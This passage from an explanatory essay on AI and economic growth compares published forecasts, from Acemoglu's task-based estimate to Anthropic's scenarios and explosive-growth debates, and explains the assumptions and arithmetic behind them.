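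If one of the five assumptions holds, the others become more likely, because AI that could do all of research could probably also design better robots and better defences against attacks. Multiplying five separate guesses would therefore give too low a probability that all five hold. For example, if each had a 70% chance of holding, multiplying would give 17%.

Moll and Imas also reject the comparison of AI with a million new workers added to the economy. Their assumptions about automation and demand suggest two differences. A million people could fill almost any job, including caring for patients and repairing roofs, whereas AI systems add a great deal of labour to some tasks and none to others. People also spend their wages, which adds demand. An AI system's earnings go to its owners, who may save a larger share.

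Adding another million workers to the American labour force of about 170 million would give a one-time increase in output of roughly 0.4%. AI would have to supply the equivalent of many millions of workers every year to change the growth rate much.

### What people want from the technology

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle starts from demand. Most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, and she thinks too few consider what the extra productivity will be for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting people's needs, so future growth depends on problems that people still want solved.

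Her example is a monk who copies manuscripts in 1450. Each one takes him about two years, and all of Europe produces perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers are producing millions of books a year. The monk might reasonably have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth, but today it accounts for 0.5% of British GDP.

In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work for three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work, an improvement of more than 20,000 times. People didn't want that much more light, so they spent the savings on other things. Electricity generation accounts for only about 2% of the economy. Coyle expects cheap machine thinking to shrink as a share of the economy in the same way, while more of the value comes from trust and human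 relationships.

This is a sound argument against measuring AI's importance by the size of the AI industry, but a weaker one against faster growth, because a small sector can speed up the rest of the economy. Coyle thinks AI's potential for discovery is immense, and she says its effect on growth depends on how much people value the discoveries. Many of the things people want most, such as a treatment for dementia, are still research problems.

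GDP could also miss part of the gain. It counts what people pay, so a service that becomes nearly free can improve their lives a lot while adding very little to measured output. Moll and Imas make the same point about AI. Disappointing GDP figures therefore wouldn't prove that AI had done little good.

### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

Electricity needed new power stations, wires and motors before a factory could use it. A company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out, with the computers and internet connection it already has. The spread of electricity from the 1880s is therefore a poor guide to how fast people get access to AI, though it may still be a good one for how fast they reorganise their work around it.

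AI might also help with the reorganising. Inference Magazine observed that deploying AI systems requires specialised knowledge, but expected most of these difficulties to shrink as models became able to carry out longer tasks. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't help redesign the factory it was going into, an AI agent may be able to move a company's records to a new system, write the connecting software and train the staff. But people still have to agree to changes such as closing a department, and they may resist those that threaten their jobs.

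Growth could also rise without faster invention. In a survey of growth models that include AI, Trammell and Korinek separate AI that increases production from AI that increases knowledge. The first kind lets capital "self-replicate", because machines can make more machines, and in the models this alone typically speeds up growth.

Adding machines now brings diminishing returns because there aren't enough people to use them. If machines did all the work, output would grow as fast as capital. Suppose an economy invests a quarter of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has three dollars of capital for every dollar of annual output. With machines doing all the work, it would grow by 25% ÷ 3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year, with no new inventions. If machines were so cheap that one dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20%.

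So Moll and Imas may go too far in requiring explosive progress in technology as well as fast automation. But the example assumes that machines do everything, including construction and maintenance, and growth of 20% requires capital to be three times as productive as in the first case.

### Adoption and output in 2026

Figures for 2026 support the claim that AI spreads quickly, but they don't yet show a matching rise in output. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in under five years, much sooner than electricity reached that share. But a firm counts as a user no matter how little it uses AI.

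Large companies are further ahead. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a report on a poll of economists, describes most companies as still experimenting or running pilots, with about a third starting to use AI more widely. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can lead companies to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices. Even so, if AI were already removing the obstacles to its own adoption, more companies should be seeing some financial effect.

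Programming is the best place to look for an effect on output, because AI is good at it and programmers adopted it early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The gains shrink at each step from writing code to using it. If activity rises 180% and releases rise 30%, coding activity per release more than doubles. Someone still has to decide what the product should do, test it and take responsibility for it. Users also have to want it, as Coyle would point out, and they have limited time for new apps. The figures probably leave out some benefits, since companies write a lot of software for their own use and some of the extra work may go into improving existing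 products.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, November 2026), Robin Hanson notes that programmers' total pay, their number multiplied by their wages, hasn't noticeably risen. He argues that it should have if AI had made them much more productive. His argument holds only if customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they don't, programmers could become far more productive while their total pay stays flat or falls. The download figures suggest that this is a real possibility.

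National statistics also don't show whether AI will cause a productivity boom. In late November, Wolfers was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom" (*AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, 2026). Computers had not yet produced a boom in the 1980s either, so the lack of one so far is consistent with forecasts of a late boom and of no boom.

### Physical and legal limits

Turning faster research into economic growth also requires mines, power grids and construction. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that a century of growth at the historical average of 3.5% would already make the world economy about 30 times larger. There aren't enough of the resources people now use to make 30 times as much of the same things. At 30% a year, the economy would grow that much in 13 years, so people would have to build new mines and power stations and develop substitute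 materials nearly eight times as fast.

This limits the quantity of output more than its value. Better medicines can be worth far more than old ones without using more metal. But the robots and data centres that would replace workers are physical goods, and AI is already competing for energy. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, warns that data centres could raise electricity prices, which would keep inflation and interest rates higher and slow the rest of the economy.

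Double-digit growth is physically possible. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant notes that many countries have achieved it while catching up with richer ones. These countries could import machines and methods that already worked and sell to customers who were already rich. An economy at the technological frontier would have to develop the machines first and work out what to use them for.

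Laws also impose limits. Inference Magazine expects people to stay responsible for what AI systems do, because someone has to be liable for mistakes. If a doctor must approve each prescription, the rule limits prescriptions to the number doctors can review, however good the AI is. Governments can change such rules, but they usually wait for evidence of safety, which takes time to collect.

### A delay or a cap

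Some obstacles only delay the gains from a technology, while others permanently limit their size. Existing factory buildings delayed the benefits of electricity but didn't permanently reduce them. A lasting preference for human nurses would cap the benefits of automation in nursing.

A long enough delay, though, has much the same effect on a forecast of growth rates as a cap. The table shows annual growth while a gain spreads evenly through an economy that would otherwise grow at 2%.

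| Total gain from AI | Spread over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 20% higher | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Output doubled | 9.3% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Output ten times higher | 28% | 14% | 8.0% |

If AI eventually made the economy ten times larger than it would otherwise have been, but took as long as electricity to do so, annual growth would never reach 10%. If AI doubled output in ten years, growth would still be just under 10%. Moll and Imas's conclusion about the next 10 to 15 years therefore doesn't depend on AI's eventual effect being small, and they explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

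The article in The Korea Times argues that there is a low cap on how much AI can raise total output. It estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. But if that happened over 15 years, growth would average 3.2% a year instead of 2%, which most finance ministers would welcome. The cap also depends on the article's expectation that AI will have little effect on construction, hospitality and care.

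Other economists who stress bottlenecks mostly describe delays. Charles Jones, for example, thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* warns that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, its effect on output may take many decades to appear. Garicano comes closer to describing a cap, since he expects work that depends on authority and authenticity to limit the gains, though he also thinks countries that reorganise well will grow faster.

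The software figures could eventually help distinguish between these two explanations. If releases and downloads catch up with the extra code over the next few years, programmers were experiencing a delay like the one in the factories. If AI keeps multiplying the amount of code while people use about as much software as before, demand is limiting the gains.

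## Reading published forecasts by what they assume about AI

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Few forecasters say whether they see AI as a tool or as a supply of researchers, but a reader can usually tell from what they calculate.

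The first thing to check in a forecast is whether it gives a yearly gain or a total one. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arnon (2025) used the Penn Wharton Budget Model to estimate that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Arnon's figure is the total gain over ten years, which is about 0.15 points a year, a tenth of the Goldman estimate.

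The next question is where new technology comes from in the calculation. If AI makes existing tasks cheaper while technology otherwise improves at its usual rate, the forecaster is treating AI as a production tool, however the introduction describes it. If AI speeds up research, the reader also needs to know whether the number of researchers still limits progress or companies can get more research by buying more computing power.

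A forecast that extends the past growth trend in effect assumes that AI will do about as much for growth as computers did, even if it never mentions AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, and the Federal Reserve both extend the trend, projecting growth of less than 2% a year for the next decade, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, and so does Goldman Sachs, which projects just over 2%.

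Goldman's forecast is far lower than its economists' 1.5 extra points would suggest, because those points apply to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. An estimate of what AI could add becomes a forecast only when someone specifies when the gain will come. A forecast can also include a gain from AI and still look ordinary if other factors offset it. The CBO first added an adjustment for AI to its baseline in February 2026, and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* describes policymakers as counting on the gains to offset drags such as trade frictions and immigration restrictions.

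### The forecasts side by side

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects forecasts going back to the Goldman estimate of March 2023. The table includes some of these and adds others. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, is the best-known sceptic. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made a similar calculation with more optimistic inputs. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek made an early case for a productivity boom.

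The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed economists and others. Anthropic published an estimate for its current models in 2025. In September 2026, it published three scenarios for the American economy, with an interactive version called *What will our economic future look like?*. Moll and Imas collected the figures from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

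| Forecast | Growth figure | Horizon | Kind of technology assumed | Does AI affect research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity up 0.07 points a year | 10 years | Production tool | No |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity up 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | 10 years | Production tool | Not in these figures |
| Briggs and Kodnani, 2023 | Up 1.5 points a year | 10 years after wide adoption | Production tool | No |
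| Anthropic, current models, 2025 | Labour productivity up 1.8 points a year | 10 years | Production tool | No |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | Up 2.8 points a year | About 10 years | Production tool and research tool | Yes |
| Surveyed economists, overall view, 2026 | GDP growth of 2.5% | 2030 and 2050 | Each economist's own view | Each economist's own view |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid, 2026 | GDP growth of 3.5% | To 2050 | Workers and researchers | Yes |
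| Anthropic, modest scenario, 2026 | GDP growth up by less than 0.5 points | 2030 | Production tool | Little, if at all |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario, 2026 | GDP growth of 15% | 2030 | Workers in most knowledge jobs | Yes, through the assumed pace of AI progress |
| Amodei, 2026 | 10% to 15% a year | No date given | Workers and researchers | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% a year or more | The coming decade | Workers and researchers | Yes |
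| Douglas, 2026 | Output doubling, or 100% a year | The 2030s | Not stated | Not stated |

The highest figures all come from people who expect AI to replace workers and researchers, or who don't say what they assume. But assuming that AI will do research doesn't always lead to a high forecast. The economists forecast 3.5% growth if AI does research on its own, and Jones and Tonetti got growth of only 2.5% by 2075 from a model in which machines take over research tasks.

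Scenario writers project even faster growth. In *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, output grows 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The scenario includes a treaty that delays superintelligence until 2040, so this growth doesn't depend on an unrestrained intelligence explosion. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the scenario's economics hard to take seriously.

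Many of the forecasters have ties to AI companies. Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Douglas's prediction, runs a competitor. Aschenbrenner manages an investment fund that bets on AI. Korinek was an academic in 2023 but now leads Anthropic's studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, notes that even assuming rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% in the institute's survey, and he suspects them of promoting their own business. That may be part of the reason, but people who already expect AI to transform the economy are also more likely to take jobs in AI.

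### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is a good forecast to practise on because the central calculation is short. It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by

share of the economy those tasks make up × average saving in their cost

Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks affected from two estimates, that AI could help with 19.9% of the economy's tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6%. He based the cost saving on experiments in writing and customer support, in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

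The gain is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

Like Acemoglu, Anthropic treats AI as a production tool in its estimate for its current models, which TIME reported. The company worked from the tasks people bring to Claude and assumed that AI would spread fully through the economy within ten years. It estimated that total factor productivity would rise by 1.1% a year, about sixteen times Acemoglu's figure. To get that result from Acemoglu's formula, AI would have to cut total costs by about 55% on every task he counts as exposed, whereas he assumes a 14.4% cut on less than a quarter of them.

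Acemoglu's first term is probably too low by now, since the estimate of exposed tasks dates from GPT-4. But he still doubts that AI use is spreading quickly. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

Neither term would change directly if AI made research more productive. Hulten's theorem covers the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, and other technological progress goes on as before. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Putting them back requires a third term:

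gain = (share of tasks × cost saving) + extra technology from faster research

The idea production function gives a rough size for this term if we keep the values from the earlier examples, with λ at 1, β at 2 and technology growing at 2% a year. If AI immediately made all research 10% more productive and businesses used each discovery at once, technology after ten years would be 1.6% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, which is more than twice Acemoglu's whole estimate. If AI doubled research productivity, technology would be about 15% more advanced.

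Raising research productivity by only about 4% would be enough to match Acemoglu's 0.66%. If discoveries took five years to reach businesses, the required increase would be about 7%. AI has probably raised productivity by more than that in AI development and some software work, but there is little evidence that it has done so in medicine, materials or energy. Leaving out research is therefore itself a forecast, and anyone who uses Acemoglu's number for a period longer than ten years needs to defend that omission separately. Research on AI could also raise the first two terms, because better models can do more tasks at lower cost.

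Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2025) include effects on research, so their estimate isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel leave these effects out but, according to Karger and colleagues, warn that their estimated gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### A survey that assumes automated research

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey separates predictions of how capable AI will become from predictions of what capable AI would do to the economy. Most forecasts combine the two. The institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey.

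Respondents first gave their overall forecasts. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Respondents then made separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability.

In the rapid scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI systems do research on their own, finishing in months or even days what used to take years, as cheaply and reliably as people. AI also surpasses every freelance programmer, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% chance of growth between 1% and 7%.

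Even when told to assume that AI will do research, the economists expected growth at a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in 1992–2001, so doubt that AI will do research can't be the only reason for their low forecasts. In their written explanations, they mentioned slow adoption, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars. They agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to higher growth, and those with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything else.

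The survey's instructions may have encouraged some of this caution, because they said that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. That is still a fair way to ask, because when a forecast assumes both capable AI and immediate adoption, the assumption about adoption is easy to miss.

Anthropic's scenarios show how much adoption matters. In the modest scenario, businesses use AI for 4% of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, though businesses don't yet use it for all the work it can do, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, Fortune (2026) reports. In the extreme scenario, AI is better than people at nearly every knowledge task.

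In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek and colleagues (2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The model takes the path of AI capabilities as given and calculates its effects on output, wages and unemployment. Anthropic links the extreme path to AI that improves itself, but whoever sets the inputs has to judge whether that will happen. The company doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

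The 15% is also the growth rate in 2030, not the average until then. In the extreme scenario, GDP that year is $44.4 trillion, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* puts current GDP at $30.77 trillion, so growth would average about 9.6% a year over four years. In the lecture covered by that article, Clark said he expects science as a whole to speed up, an assumption that makes the extreme path plausible to him.

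### Why the disagreement lasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether people who disagree about the long-term future could persuade each other. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. For one question, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median initial estimate was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts.

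Participants explained their reasoning and read one another's arguments. They could also win rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand its case. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the AI experts' was still 25%, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying the other side's main arguments, and had to summarise them in a way the other side accepted. Their forecasts didn't converge either. This follow-up was mainly about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is better evidence about how people argue over AI than about growth.

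In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy, who has argued about explosive growth for years, thinks the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, and people are right not to change their minds much in response. In his view, their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. One of his examples is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. The model doesn't show which assumptions are right.

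Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and remain far apart. Suppose an observation is twice as likely when explosive growth is coming as when growth will stay ordinary. Someone who starts at a 25% probability of explosive growth should move to 40%, and someone who starts at 2.5% should move to about 5%. To move the second person to 25%, the observation would have to be 13 times as likely in the explosive case as in the ordinary one.

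Clancy's explanation fits the tournament well, but the participants finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and were arguing about systems that didn't exist. Measurements of how much research AI does could be much stronger evidence than any of those arguments, so the two sides could still converge.

Researchers also disagree about why growth forecasts differ. Cunningham thinks the main reason is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with their survey and found that different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the variation. They also found more disagreement within each group than between groups. This does not fit well with a simple conflict between economists and technologists, although median forecasts can hide such a conflict. For example, two groups can have the same median forecast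 of 2.5% growth while one thinks explosive growth is ten times as likely as the other does.

Each side also suspects the other of generalising from its surroundings, and both could be right. Moll and Imas think people in AI may assume that the rest of the economy is changing as fast as their own workplaces. The writer Sebastian Mallaby said in an interview published by Faster, Please! that people who don't use the latest AI tools have little feel for what those tools can do.

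### Clancy and Besiroglu

Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, debated the question in Asterisk in 2023 with Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch and MIT. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade, and asked how likely it would be once AI could do most or all of the work people do. Besiroglu said 65%, while Clancy said 10% to 20% and thought that explosive growth, if it happened, would probably be close to the tenfold minimum.

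Clancy relied on the history of automation. Suppose every research task takes 1% more hours each year because ideas are getting harder to find, and machines take over 1% of the tasks each year. The people who did those tasks can move to the remaining ones, which gives each about 1% more workers. The extra workers offset the extra hours, so growth stays at 2%. He thought this was a fair description of the twentieth century.

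Besiroglu replied that AI could take over many tasks at once. Even if a quarter of tasks always required people, he thought output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold, because machines would do the rest and people would concentrate on that quarter. The weak-link formula gives results near the lower end of this range. With an elasticity of one half, output would rise 16-fold if machines did three-quarters of the work at no cost and everyone moved to the last quarter. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it would rise about sevenfold.

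A 16-fold gain adds about 15 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over twenty years, but less than 3 if it takes a century. Besiroglu similarly said that slow growth would require automation to be drawn out over about a century. He expected it to go much faster because companies can increase computing power quickly.

Besiroglu and Clancy also disagreed about slow experiments. Besiroglu thought that engineers with a large budget could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting to learn from each failure. Clancy called this and several similar replies speculative. He expected many small obstacles to add up, though no single one would prevent explosive growth. Besiroglu's point is reasonable for rockets but weaker for clinical trials, because late side effects still take time to appear.

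By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25% and 75% was defensible. The top of Clancy's range was five points below the bottom of that one, so they were closer than their opening numbers suggested.

Besiroglu and Ege Erdil then set out the case more fully in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which reviews nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of controlling AI. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to settle the matter and complained that many lacked numbers, but they also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unjustified. Karger and colleagues report the pair's estimate as a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. Besiroglu and Erdil argue, in part, that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one, which would raise output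 even without faster research.

Besiroglu and Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes Besiroglu as Mechanize's chief executive in October 2025. He therefore now has a financial interest in automation, but he made these forecasts before starting the company.

### What a bet or a warning commits people to

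Moll has bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A bet makes a forecaster commit to a definition and a date, but this one tests only the most extreme predictions. He would still win if growth reached 10% a year, which would be extraordinary. He might even win if Anthropic's extreme scenario came true in 2030, because if total GDP grew by 15% while the population was also growing, GDP per person would grow by slightly less than 15%.

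Warnings from economists can be much vaguer. More than 200 of them, including Nobel laureates, said in July 2026 that AI's impact could eclipse that of the Industrial Revolution, according to a summary on Feedbagel's *What Economists Are Missing About AI*. This comparison is consistent with very different growth rates. The Industrial Revolution raised growth in output per person from close to zero to nearly 2% a year. Adding another two percentage points would bring growth to about 4%, but multiplying it by the same factor again would make it explosive. "Could" also leaves open whether the signatories think the chance of this is 5% or 50%.

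### Combining the cases

Someone who has to produce a single forecast can give a probability to each kind of technology AI might be, estimate growth for each, and report all of the cases. This is better than averaging the published forecasts. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for a 15-year forecast.

| What AI turns out to be | Probability | Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years |
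|---|---|---|---|
| Another technology that keeps growth on trend | 45% | 2% | 1.3 times |
| An unusually strong tool for production and research | 35% | 3.5% | 1.7 times |
| A supply of research capacity, held back by slow steps | 15% | 6% | 2.4 times |
| A supply of research capacity, with few slow steps left | 5% | 30% | 51 times |

The probability-weighted average growth rate is 4.5%. None of the four cases has growth of 4.5%, and there is an 80% chance that growth will be lower. A government that planned its pensions around 4.5% would probably run short of money.

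Averaging the size of the economy gives a very different answer. The weighted average is 4.1 times today's output, equivalent to 9.9% growth a year. More than 60% of that average comes from the explosive case, which has only a 5% chance. If a forecaster raised that chance to 10% and lowered the chance of trend growth to 40%, the equivalent growth rate would rise from 9.9% to 13.4%. The median, the growth rate with half of the probability on either side, would stay at 3.5%.

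The median is therefore the safer choice if a budget needs one number, provided that the forecaster also reports the chance of explosive growth. A finance ministry might reasonably plan for 3.5% growth and still want to know whether the chance of 30% growth is one in twenty or one in a thousand. The probabilities should also depend on the forecast's horizon, because slow adoption makes the first two cases more likely over five years, but companies have much more time to automate the last slow steps over fifty.
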